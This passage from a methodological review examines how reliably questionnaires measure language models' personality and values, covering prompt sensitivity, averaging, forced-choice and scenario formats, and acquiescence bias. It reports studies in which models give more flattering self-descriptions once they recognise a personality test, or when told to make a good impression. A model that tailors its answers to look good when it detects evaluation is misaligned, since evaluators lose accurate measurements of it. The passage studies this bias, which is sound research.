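*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies a fuller version of this formula to language models that grade English learners' written requests. The data are simulated, so they illustrate the arithmetic but aren't evidence about real models. Repeated runs of one prompt and model agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94. But when Kishore counted differences between prompts and models as error, the reliability of a single grade was 0.74. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four prompts with one run each raised it to 0.84.

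Averaging over several models helped even more, but it makes no sense in a self-report assessment, where the researcher wants to measure the model itself. Kishore also gave the simulated models a shared bias towards longer texts. The averaged grades still passed every check of reliability and agreement with human graders, and only a separate analysis of text length revealed the bias.

Real data also show that rewording a prompt usually changes the results more than rerunning it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares how often two answers differ in correctness with the same wording and with different wordings. They differed more often with different wordings in 11 of 12 settings. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, Qwen3-8B's answers differed in 6.6 per cent of cases with the same wording and 17.2 per cent with different wordings.

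In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) measured variation between runs and between prompts on ten questions about values, such as the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. They gave 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one prompt ten times and then 30 prompts that differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. For each model and question, they added the two standard deviations and divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, meaning the noise exceeded the differences between models that the questions were supposed to reveal.

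Adding the standard deviations overstates the combined noise, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge. In the example above, it would give 0.7 instead of 0.5. The ratio also describes a single administration, so an average over all 30 prompts would be less noisy. But that average would depend on which prompts the researcher included. Friendly and combative tones both tended to move the models in the same direction, relative to a neutral tone, on a map of cultural values. An average over all three tones therefore differs from an average over neutral prompts, and adding more prompts in the same proportions wouldn't remove the difference.

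Prompt wording doesn't always matter much. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that it explained less than 0.5 per cent of the variance in an average safety rating, while the choice of rating model explained 43.8 per cent. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find out where the error comes from before spending money on reducing it. The same analysis shows that a longer questionnaire is no substitute for more prompts, because if a prompt shifts the answers to all the items in one direction, adding items doesn't remove the shift.

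### A favourable result from 2024

In *On the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (EMNLP 2024), Huang and colleagues found stable scores across 2,500 settings. These were every combination of five instructions from earlier studies, five versions of the BFI items, ten languages, five styles of option label and two option orders. Each model answered at temperature zero. The models are now several generations old.

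The researchers considered a model's scores stable if they varied less across settings than people's scores vary from person to person. The table gives the standard deviations.

| Trait | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Extraversion | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
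| Agreeableness | 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Neuroticism | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini meet the criterion on every trait. GPT-4-Turbo misses it on three of the five, although Huang and colleagues list it among the stable models. They used a plot of Llama's scores to judge it less consistent, but its spread is smaller than GPT-4-Turbo's on four traits.

The criterion is also lenient, because a model can meet it and still be sensitive to the prompt. The human figures show how much people differ from each other, not how much rewording the questionnaire changes one person's score. With a standard deviation of 0.4, two randomly chosen settings would typically give GPT-3.5-Turbo scores about 0.45 points apart.

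This partly reconciles the result with that of Gupta and colleagues, who found large differences between three instructions. Huang and colleagues included all three and attribute the disagreement to scoring. They say the earlier study used the most likely answer, while their own used the average.

Averaging over the other prompt settings probably matters too. When Huang and colleagues compared one instruction with the other four, each side of the comparison covered at least 500 settings, so effects that appeared only in certain combinations largely cancelled out. For instance, nearly all of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 77 outlying results came from numbered options in descending order in Arabic or Chinese. Across all the features of the prompt, only 7 of 135 such comparisons showed a difference above 0.15. These results support averaging over prompts more than they support relying on any single prompt.

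Averaging only reduces error from the features that the researcher varies. One wording of the items gave GPT-3.5-Turbo an extraversion score 0.26 points above the average of the other wordings, and another gave a score 0.29 points below. Those two wordings were about 0.44 points apart, even though each average covered 500 settings. A researcher who varied everything except the item wording would still have had this error.

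### Twenty-two newer models, one prompt

Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, tested much newer models but measured only variation between runs. They gave 22 models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5, 11 questionnaires in Russian on personality, aggression, attachment, anxiety and depression. Each model completed them three times at each available temperature, which for most models meant 0, 1 and the provider's default.

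To measure stability, Fedorinina and colleagues divided the standard deviation of each score by its average. Across scales, this ratio averaged 7 per cent for GigaChat, a Russian model, 21 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 34 per cent for DeepSeek-V4. Personality scores were very stable, while anxiety and depression scores varied most. Part of this contrast may come from the measure, because a standard deviation of 1 is 50 per cent of an average of 2 but 2.5 per cent of an average of 40. They acknowledge that averages near zero inflate some, but not all, of the largest figures.

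All of these runs used the same prompt, so they shared its error at every temperature, like the thirty runs in the illustrative table. The researchers tried several prompts beforehand but chose the one with the fewest refusals and the most usable answers, without comparing the scores. The chosen prompt tells the model that it is a human taking a psychological questionnaire. This could push all 22 models' scores in one direction, and the results therefore describe the models in that role rather than their default behavior.

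Fedorinina and colleagues also compared these scores with answers that seven of the models gave in chat applications, where the models appeared more hostile. This comparison can't test prompt sensitivity because several things changed at once. The chat prompt asked for an accurate answer instead of the first one that came to mind, and the applications could remember earlier conversations with their users.

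The same limit applies to other results from repeated runs. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports near-perfect correlations between runs, but explicitly interprets them only as agreement between repeated samples from the same models.

### A practical procedure

A researcher who wants to average over prompts can combine recommendations from several of these studies:

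1. **Write the prompts before looking at any scores.** Kishore suggests six to ten paraphrases, with two experts confirming that they are equivalent. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends also varying option labels, option order, punctuation and whether the prompt uses a statement or a question. Item order should vary too if the model sees several items at once.
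2. **Run a pilot with several runs per prompt.** *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that a single run per prompt mixes prompt effects with chance. In the illustrative example, sixteen single runs would show a spread of about 0.5, although the prompts account for only 0.4.
3. **Decide how many prompts to use.** Lin suggests repeating a prompt until the 95 per cent confidence interval is within, say, 0.2 points of the average. In the example, nine runs of one prompt would meet this target despite a prompt error of 0.4. Applied to different prompts with one run each, the same rule would require about 24.
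4. **Report the spread across prompts beside the average.** The uncertainty of the average shrinks as the researcher adds prompts, but the spread doesn't, and it shows how far the score from any one prompt may lie from the average.

Nguyen and Ahmad recommend fixing the set of prompts in advance, because a researcher with many to choose from can otherwise report whichever gives the most interesting result. Messing cites a study of text labelling in which someone who chose models and prompts in order to mislead could have reversed the direction of 68 per cent of the significant effects.

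The spread of scores depends on how much the prompts differ, so a small spread is not reassuring if the prompts are nearly identical. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), scores varied less when the researchers changed only a line of role-play framing than when they rewrote the questions. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), researchers averaged results from a values questionnaire over five prompts, each written by a different language model. All five models got the same instruction, to make the original prompt clear and suitable for language models, which may have made the versions more alike than prompts written by independent researchers.

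An average can also hide a bias that is visible in the spread of scores. Suppose a model always chooses option A, and the researcher reverses the options in half of the prompts. On a forward-keyed item, the model scores 5 in one order and 1 in the other, for an average of 3. Adding more prompts would make that average very precise, but it still wouldn't measure the trait. This is a problem for the optimistic view in *The Ethics Engine* (2025) that the mean and variance over many phrasings reveal a model's "psychological center of gravity", because any set of scores has a mean, even if no stable tendency produced it.

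Researchers have tested parts of this procedure. Several studies have measured how wording, labels and option order affect scores, and Messing tested the benefit of averaging on MMLU, where the correct answers are known. Even after all the available questions were in use, averaging over more prompts kept reducing the error in the estimated accuracy, eventually to about half that of a single-prompt design. Self-reports have no known correct answers to compare against. Schwager and colleagues propose averaging over their prompt variants and comparing the result with real people's answers, but they haven't tested this. Even a successful test would show only how well a model simulates people, not whether averaging brings the default model's self-description closer to its behavior.

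## Do forced-choice or scenario questions work better than rating scales?

Forced-choice questions, in which a model compares statements instead of rating each one, make it harder for the model to give itself a flattering profile. Scenario questions, which ask what someone should do in a described situation, produce far fewer refusals than questions that ask the model about itself. The evidence that either format makes scores more stable is weaker, partly because changing the format often changes what the questionnaire measures.

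### Flattering answers

People who describe themselves tend to claim traits others admire and deny traits others dislike. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to work by Edwards in the 1950s and lists scales designed to detect it, with statements such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Hardly anyone could truthfully agree with that, so a person who agrees with many such statements is probably trying to look good. Because people share this bias, repeating the questionnaire doesn't reveal it.

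*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of this bias in language models. The researchers gave eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied the number of questions per prompt. Each prompt started a new conversation. The table shows GPT-4's scores, with the change in standard deviations (SDs) of people's scores in the last column.

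| Trait | 1 question per prompt | 20 questions per prompt | Change in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved in the direction that people usually prefer. The other models' scores moved the same way. Going from one to ten questions per prompt shifted scores by an average of 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2.

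Salecha and colleagues think a longer list of questions makes it obvious that the prompt is a personality test. After seeing five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5, whose answers shifted less, did so 45 per cent of the time. When the prompt told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey, its answers to single questions shifted about as much as they did with five questions at a time. This result is more convincing because batch size can also affect answers for other reasons, such as copying within a reply.

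Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference, so averaging over such variants would not have removed the bias. Only wording every item in the negative helped much, reducing GPT-4's shift from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. The experiment doesn't show that the single-question scores were the accurate ones. Most of them lie near the middle of the scale, where a model that avoids describing itself would also score.

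### Why a comparison limits flattery

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had two models rate the desirability of personality statements from 1 to 9. "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" both averaged 9.00. On a rating scale, a model can fully agree with both and look both agreeable and emotionally stable. If it has to choose which one describes it better, neither choice is more flattering. Ideally, its choice then reflects its traits, although it could also reflect a preference for whichever statement comes first.

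The comparison works only if the statements are about equally desirable. "Worry about things" averaged 2.70, so a model comparing it with "Respect others" would have an obvious flattering choice. Two unflattering statements can also make a good pair. "Get stressed out easily" averaged 1.93 and "Find it difficult to get down to work" averaged 1.95, so a respondent who sees them together can deny one only by leaning towards the other or calling them equally accurate.

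### Thirty matched pairs

Okada and colleagues used an optimisation program to select 30 pairs from a pool of 98 statements. The statements in each pair measured different traits and differed in desirability by at most 0.18 points. Each trait appeared in 12 pairs. The desirability ratings came from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which each rated every statement 30 times. On a separate list of 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's.

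The respondents were 50 personas with known trait levels. The researchers drew these levels at random, with the traits correlated as they are in people, and turned them into lists of adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". They needed to know the levels because a question format can reduce faking without measuring the traits. For example, a model that answered "about the same" to every pair would show no socially desirable responding, but its scores would not reflect the persona's traits.

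Nine models took part: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite; and Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Each model completed four questionnaires as every persona, one for each combination of two formats and two instructions. In one format, it rated each of the 60 statements on a seven-point scale. In the other, it compared the statements in pairs, answering from 1 if the left statement was much more accurate to 7 if the right one was. The honest instruction was to present itself as it really is, and the fake-good instruction was to give "a really good impression".

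### Turning comparisons into scores

Counting how often a model chooses each trait gives misleading scores. If the chosen trait in each pair gets one point, every model that answers thirty pairs gets 30 points in total, so a model that gains three points for agreeableness must lose three elsewhere. Such scores, which psychologists call ipsative, can show which traits are strongest within one profile but not whether one model is more agreeable than another, because no model can score high on everything.

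Okada and colleagues instead used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate trait levels from the pattern of a respondent's answers. In their version, each statement has a pull on the respondent. The pull is the respondent's trait level multiplied by how strongly the statement reflects that trait, with the sign flipped for reverse-keyed statements. The answer to a pair depends on the difference:

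comparison = (pull of the right statement − pull of the left statement) / √2

A large positive value makes answers near 7 likely, and a large negative value makes answers near 1 likely. Each pair has six thresholds that convert the comparison into probabilities for the seven answers. Dividing by √2 only keeps the numbers on a similar scale to those for single ratings. The software then looks for the trait levels, strengths and thresholds that best explain all the answers at once.

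This invented example shows what happens when a respondent fakes. A trait level of zero is average, both statements have a strength of 1, and faking improves each trait by one unit.

| | Honest | Faking |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1 | 2 |
| Neuroticism | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pull of "Respect others" (left) | 1 | 2 |
| Pull of "Remain calm under pressure" (right) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Comparison | −1.06 | −1.06 |

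Both statements become more attractive by the same amount, so the answer stays the same. On a rating scale, both ratings would have risen.

### Less faking, and less information

Okada and colleagues measured faking by subtracting each persona's honest score from its fake-good score. They divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes across personas, and set the sign so that a positive result meant a more desirable profile. With nine models and five traits, this gave 45 results per format. Under the rating scale, all 45 were positive and statistically significant, and they were comparable in size to those found in people told to fake. Under forced choice, only 4 were significant.

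Some of the other 41 were nonzero, but with 50 personas and a correction for the number of tests, a shift has to reach roughly half a standard deviation to count as significant. Okada and colleagues treat anything above 0.2 as more than negligible, and report that some models still shifted noticeably under forced choice.

To check that the scores were still informative, the researchers correlated the estimated trait levels with the levels they had assigned to the personas. The rating scale often recovered the assigned levels better than the forced-choice format did. Most of the forced-choice correlations were at least 0.50, which the researchers consider acceptable (they consider 0.70 strong). A correlation of 0.50 is a modest standard here because it leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained, even though the prompt had described all five traits in plain adjectives.

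Some of the loss may come from having fewer answers. Both formats used the same 60 statements, but the rating scale collected 60 answers and the forced-choice format only 30. Okada and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend comparing the formats with equal numbers of answers.

The pairing probably accounts for some of the rest. In the example above, a persona that really was one unit better on both traits would give the same answer as the one that was faking. The same is true of all 30 pairs, because the two statements in each pair either both point towards the desirable end of their traits or both point away from it. The scoring model can recover some of the missing information when the statements differ in strength. But the closer a model comes to raising all five traits equally, the less the change shows up in the scores, whether it is fake or real. The fall from 45 significant shifts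 to 4 therefore shows that the forced-choice scores were much less sensitive to a general improvement, not that the models answered more honestly.

This trade is reasonable when the researcher wants to know which traits stand out in a profile, but poor for judging whether one model is better adjusted overall than another. Okada and colleagues suggest that rating scales may be preferable for recovering a persona under strictly honest conditions, and forced-choice matched pairs for audits and safety surveys, where a model may drift towards answers that make a good impression.

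The study's test of faking was also deliberately strong. Models that improved their scores were following an instruction to make a good impression, so the 45 significant shifts show how far scores can move on a rating scale, not how far they move in ordinary use. The study is good evidence about one response bias but little evidence about prompt sensitivity, because it didn't compare the two formats under reworded instructions or relabelled options.

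### Does asking for honesty help?

Telling the model to answer honestly is the simplest way to try to reduce flattering answers. This experiment can't show whether it works, because every questionnaire came with either the honest or the fake-good instruction, with no neutral condition for comparison.

The honest instruction may even introduce some bias, because it begins by telling the model that it will complete a personality questionnaire. Much the same information made GPT-4's answers more flattering in Salecha and colleagues' experiment. If it had the same effect here, both conditions would contain the bias, and subtracting one from the other would remove it.

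The correlations with the assigned profiles wouldn't reveal the problem either. If a model made every persona one point more agreeable than its description, the most agreeable personas would still have the highest scores, and the correlation would be unchanged. A better test would run the same personas with no instruction, with an honesty instruction and with a fake-good instruction, and compare the scores' levels as well as their ranking.

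An honesty instruction is harder to interpret with the default model, because "as you really are" doesn't give the model a description to match, as a persona prompt does. A change in the scores would show that the instruction had an effect, but not that the new scores were more accurate.

### Ranking statements without a persona

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, tried forced choice on default models. Two small open-weight models (GLM-4-9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and four larger ones (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) ranked the statements in blocks of three by how similar each was to the model's "nature as an AI". The statements came from a 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO. Statements in the same block could differ by up to two points on a ten-point desirability scale, so they were matched much more loosely than Okada and colleagues'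 pairs.

The top statement earned its trait 1 point, the middle one 0 and the last one −1, with the signs flipped for reverse-keyed statements. In both formats the models scored high on conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism and extraversion, but extraversion was much lower under forced choice. Li and colleagues suggest that the lower score is closer to the models' real characteristics, since a language model has no need for parties or friendships.

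The way answers are counted could produce the same result by itself. In a block of three flattering statements, a higher score for one trait means a lower score for another. If the model keeps favoring the conscientious, agreeable and calm statements, its extraversion and openness scores have to be lower, even if it would have agreed with the extraverted and open statements on a rating scale.

Li and colleagues also report that five of the six models answered more consistently under forced choice. Their consistency index has a maximum of 1 in both formats.

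| Model | Forced choice | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.824 | 0.333 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.784 | 0.853 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.858 | 0.777 |
| GPT-4o | 0.923 | 0.733 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.901 | 0.668 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.928 | 0.701 |

These columns can't be compared directly, because the forced-choice index reflects sensitivity to order, while the rating-scale index reflects whether the model contradicts itself on items with opposite keying. For forced choice, the researchers showed every block in all six orders and calculated how often the model ranked the same statement of each pair higher. A model that ranked at random would score about 0.66. For the rating scale, they compared the average answer to forward-keyed items with the average answer to reverse-keyed items after flipping the scale. A model that answered 4 to everything would score a perfect 1.

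The forced-choice figures on their own still show that GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek scored far above chance, so their rankings did not depend mainly on the order of the statements. Four of the models also took the test in six languages, and their indices ranged from 0.79 for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Arabic to 0.94 for GPT-4o in Russian. The rankings were therefore steady within each language, but they may have differed between languages.

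Li and colleagues varied the temperature, from 0 to 1, only in the forced-choice test, so they had no rating-scale results against which to check their abstract's claim that forced choice is less affected by temperature. Claude and DeepSeek barely changed over this range, while the two smallest models became less consistent above 0.7.

The claim that forced choice better captures differences between models also has mixed support. Forced choice separated conscientiousness from agreeableness more clearly within most of the profiles. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, which differed from the other models on the rating scale, looked much more like them under forced choice. Without known profiles to compare against, the researchers couldn't tell which format measured it more accurately.

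Okada and colleagues say that Li and colleagues also explored self-reflection prompting, but Li and colleagues' paper contains no such experiment. Li and colleagues suggest that ranking a whole block of statements may encourage honest answers because it takes more effort than rating one statement, but they leave this hypothesis for later research.

### Asking for advice instead of a self-description

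*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* introduces TRAIT, a test that replaces self-descriptive statements with everyday situations. TRAIT builds on the 71 items of the BFI and the Short Dark Triad. GPT-4 expanded these items into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour, then drew on a large database of common-sense knowledge to write five situations for each description. The resulting 8,000 questions cover eight traits.

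In a shortened example for extraversion, a user says that walking clears the mind but that inviting friends has made the walks sociable instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. The model can recommend walking alone, keeping the walks sociable, taking up a quiet hobby or inviting a friend to a mindfulness class. The second and fourth options count as high extraversion, and the score is the percentage of questions on which the model prefers a high option. Two psychology graduates checked 200 items and could tell high options from low ones 97.5 per cent of the time.

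The researchers compared TRAIT with four self-report questionnaires on eight models: GPT-3.5 and seven open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In one of the questionnaires, Anthropic-Eval, respondents answer whether they would say each of 8,000 statements written by a language model. The table covers the Big Five, so it leaves out one of the four questionnaires, the Short Dark Triad. It gives the percentage of questions the models refused, in free text and in multiple choice, and the percentage of answers that changed when the researchers used three different prompts, reversed the options or paraphrased the question.

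| Test | Refused, free text | Refused, multiple choice | Changed with prompt | Changed with option order | Changed with paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI | 53.9 | 30.8 | 37.2 | 62.0 | 22.9 |
| IPIP-NEO, 300 items | 49.5 | 28.1 | 44.5 | 62.3 | 24.5 |
| Anthropic-Eval | 41.7 | 17.4 | 27.2 | 36.7 | 27.1 |
| TRAIT | 3.1 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 33.5 | 24.5 |

The drop in refusals is large, but the change of subject probably caused it. TRAIT's questions are requests for advice, which chat models routinely answer, rather than questions about whether the model is sociable. They therefore give the model no reason to reply that an AI has no personality.

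The gain in steadiness is much smaller. TRAIT answers changed far less often than BFI answers when the options were reordered, but slightly more often when the item was reworded. Anthropic-Eval is the closest comparison, because it is just as long and its answers also fall into two categories. Averaged over changes to the prompt, option order and item wording, 29.8 per cent of TRAIT answers changed, compared with 30.3 per cent of Anthropic-Eval answers. GPT-3.5 was clearly steadier on Anthropic-Eval's yes-or-no self-reports. Changing the prompt altered 13.3 per cent of those answers, compared with 29.3 per cent for TRAIT, and reversing the options altered 8.3 per cent, compared with 19.2 per cent. TRAIT's advantage over the BFI may therefore come more from having two answer categories than from describing situations.

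A third of answers changing with option order is also a lot in absolute terms, since random choices between high and low would change half the time. Gemma 2B's answers changed 50.3 per cent of the time. TRAIT's scoring averages over two arrangements of the options, which keeps a preference for one position from biasing the total but doesn't make individual answers more consistent.

TRAIT's lead over Anthropic-Eval was wider on the three dark traits, where an average of 24.4 per cent of its answers changed, compared with 35.5 per cent for Anthropic-Eval. Some of this gap may arise because models choose the more flattering option. TRAIT doesn't match its options for desirability, and chat models seldom recommend manipulating or exploiting people. GPT-4 chose the high-psychopathy option on only 0.3 per cent of the psychopathy questions. If a model avoids an option under every prompt because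 it is undesirable, its answers will be stable for the same reason that flattering self-ratings are.

### Advice and personality

Good advice depends on the situation, so a model's recommendation may reveal little about the model's personality. In one TRAIT question, the user is invited to a fashionable show but has a crucial project deadline the next day. GPT-4 recommended staying home to work, which counts as low extraversion. In another, a lonely user asks about attending a dating event, and GPT-4 encouraged them to go, which counts as high extraversion. A very sociable adviser could sensibly have given either reply.

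The answers across situations also suggest that any general tendency for extraversion was weak. Each description of behaviour has five situations, and a strong general tendency would produce the same kind of answer in most of them. For extraversion, all five answers agreed for 13.9 per cent of the descriptions and split three to two for 53.1 per cent. For five coin tosses, the figures would be about 6 and 63 per cent. Conscientiousness looked more like a general tendency, with all five answers agreeing for 46.4 per cent of the descriptions.

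TRAIT treats this variation as normal, since people also behave differently in different contexts, and defines personality as an observable pattern of responses rather than an inner cause. Under that definition, a percentage over 1,000 situations is a legitimate summary of how a model advises. Averaging over that many situations also removes much of the noise, so differences between models can be statistically clear even where single answers look almost random.

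But such a percentage is not a more reliable version of the self-report score, because the tests give different scores for the same model. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4 scored 58 for openness on TRAIT, 73 on the BFI and 81 on Anthropic-Eval. A researcher who switches from a questionnaire to scenarios has to show that the new score measures the trait, and can't rely on the evidence that psychologists have collected for the original items.

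### Letting the model answer in its own words

*LMLPA*, published in a journal in June 2025, replaces the rating scale with a written answer. It turns the 44 BFI items into open questions about language use. For example, "Is depressed, blue" becomes a question about how far the model generates text expressing sadness, hopelessness or low energy. The model answers in one sentence, which must contain "always", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never" and give a reason. GPT-4-Turbo then scores the sentence from 1 to 5. Its scores for 44 answers correlated at 0.83 to 0.88 with those of three human raters who knew the Big Five well.

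The main evidence of greater reliability comes from comparing scores before and after the researchers reversed a scale. GPT-4-Turbo answered the questions at temperature zero, and the researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that counts small disagreements as less serious than large ones. In the main comparison, weighted kappa was 0.401 for the BFI and 0.877 for the new system.

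| What the researchers reversed | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| The BFI's scale, seen by the model answering | 0.401 |
| The list of frequency words, seen by the model answering | 0.730 |
| The scoring scale, seen by the model rating the answers | 0.877 |

The figures of 0.401 and 0.877 come from different tests. The researchers changed the prompt of the model that described itself for the BFI, but changed the rater's prompt for the new system. The 0.877 therefore shows that GPT-4-Turbo could score a written sentence consistently, not that it would write a similar sentence under a different prompt.

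The middle row is the better comparison, because there too the change affected the model describing itself. The increase from 0.401 to 0.730 is still substantial, though with only 44 questions the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.175 to 0.626 and 0.554 to 0.905). The 0.730 also includes a correction to one question, which asked how far the model produces disrespectful text. GPT-4-Turbo wrote in one version that it never does and in the other that it always strives to be respectful, and the researchers counted these as the same answer. Written replies made this correction possible, because a bare "never" and "always" would have looked like opposite answers.

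Even so, reversing the BFI's scale was a harder test than reversing the list of frequency words. Reversing the scale changed what each number meant, so a model that kept giving the same digit would contradict itself, whereas reversing the words changed only their order, not their meanings. The improvement might therefore come from replacing numbers with words, which a rating scale with verbal options could do without a second model to score the answers. The new wording of the questions is a less likely cause, since Tosato and colleagues found that items rewritten to suit language models were about as unstable as the originals.

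The written format also does little to prevent self-flattering answers. The prompt identifies the questions as a personality test, and "never" is as obviously the attractive answer to a question about disrespectful text as "disagree strongly" is to an item about being rude. The rewritten questions do give researchers a way to catch false answers. Nobody can check whether a model is "depressed, blue", but a researcher can collect its ordinary replies and count how many express sadness.

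## Does high internal consistency show a trait or a response bias?

High internal consistency can show either a trait or a response bias, but reverse-keyed items can separate the two. A sociable respondent should reject "Tends to be quiet", while a respondent who agrees with everything will accept it. Meyer and colleagues used this difference to compare 56 default models. On a standard personality inventory, response bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, and traits accounted for the rest.

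### One equation and two estimates

Meyer and colleagues treat each answer as the sum of four parts:

answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

The midpoint of a five-point scale is 3. Keying is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, so a trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions. Bias moves all answers towards the high end of the scale if it is positive and towards the low end if it is negative. Noise varies from item to item and largely averages out.

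A researcher can therefore estimate both quantities from a respondent's average answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, before flipping any scales:

trait = midpoint + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − midpoint

Suppose a model's answers average 4.2 on the forward-keyed items for extraversion and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. It agrees that it is outgoing and, almost as strongly, that it is quiet. Its trait estimate is 3 + 0.4 / 2 = 3.2, and its bias is 8.0 / 2 − 3 = 1.0. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would give it an extraversion score of 4.2, which looks very extraverted, while one with only reverse-keyed items would give it 6 − 3.8 = 2.2, which looks rather introverted.

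Questionnaires with both kinds of item give scores in between:

score = trait + (1 − 2 × share of reverse-keyed items) × bias

The BFI reverse-keys three of its eight extraversion items, so this model would score 3.45. If the scale had equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items (balanced keying), the bias would cancel out and the score would be 3.2.

### What bias does to alpha

The share of reverse-keyed items also determines how reliable a biased set of answers looks. For example, if models differ only in bias, their raw answers to any two items on a ten-item questionnaire might correlate at 0.6. Flipping the scale of a reverse-keyed item changes its correlation with every forward-keyed item to −0.6. Two reverse-keyed items still correlate at 0.6, because the researcher flips both.

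| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Mean correlation between items | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 5 | −0.07 | −1.67 |

If the models differed only in the trait, and as strongly as they differ in bias here, every correlation would be 0.6 after flipping the reverse-keyed items, and alpha would be 0.94 in all four rows. An alpha of 0.85 on a questionnaire with one reverse-keyed item can occur even when the models don't differ in the trait at all. On a balanced questionnaire, bias can't produce a high alpha, and a negative alpha suggests that bias outweighs the trait.

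### Fifty-six models and two human samples

Meyer and colleagues tested 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. They used 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait or facet. Five were the Big Five scales of the 300-item IPIP-NEO, for which they had answers from 20,993 people. The other 24 measured willingness to take risks, through questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries, and 1,507 people had completed those. Labelling the risky option A in some lottery problems and B in others serves the same purpose as reverse-keying, because a model that always picks B will then sometimes take the risk and sometimes avoid it.

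For personality, the researchers correlated respondents' average answers to forward-keyed items with their average answers to reverse-keyed items. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. The last column leaves out the five models that gave the same number for all 300 items.

| Trait | People | All 56 models | 51 models |
|---|---|---|---|
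| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

Adding 1 to a correlation and halving the result gives the share of the variation that comes from bias. For extraversion in the models, this is (1 + 0.81) / 2, or about 90 per cent. Across the five traits, the share is 81 to 90 per cent in models and 9 to 16 per cent in people. Without the five constant responders, the share for models is still about 78 to 87 per cent, so those responders don't explain the result. Trouble with negation doesn't explain it either, because the correlations changed by no more than 0.08 when the researchers left out reverse-keyed items that contained a negative word.

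Some models were biased towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. Training models to please users is an unlikely explanation, because it should push them all towards agreement. Socially desirable responding doesn't count as bias in this method, because a model that accepts flattering items and rejects unflattering ones looks the same as a model with a strong trait.

Across all 29 instruments, models looked less consistent as the share of reverse-keyed items rose. That share had a correlation of −0.95 with the mean correlation between items in models, and −0.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96, and models looked more consistent than people. On balanced instruments, models looked less consistent than people, with a mean correlation between items close to zero and an alpha as low as −0.52 on one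 behavioural task.

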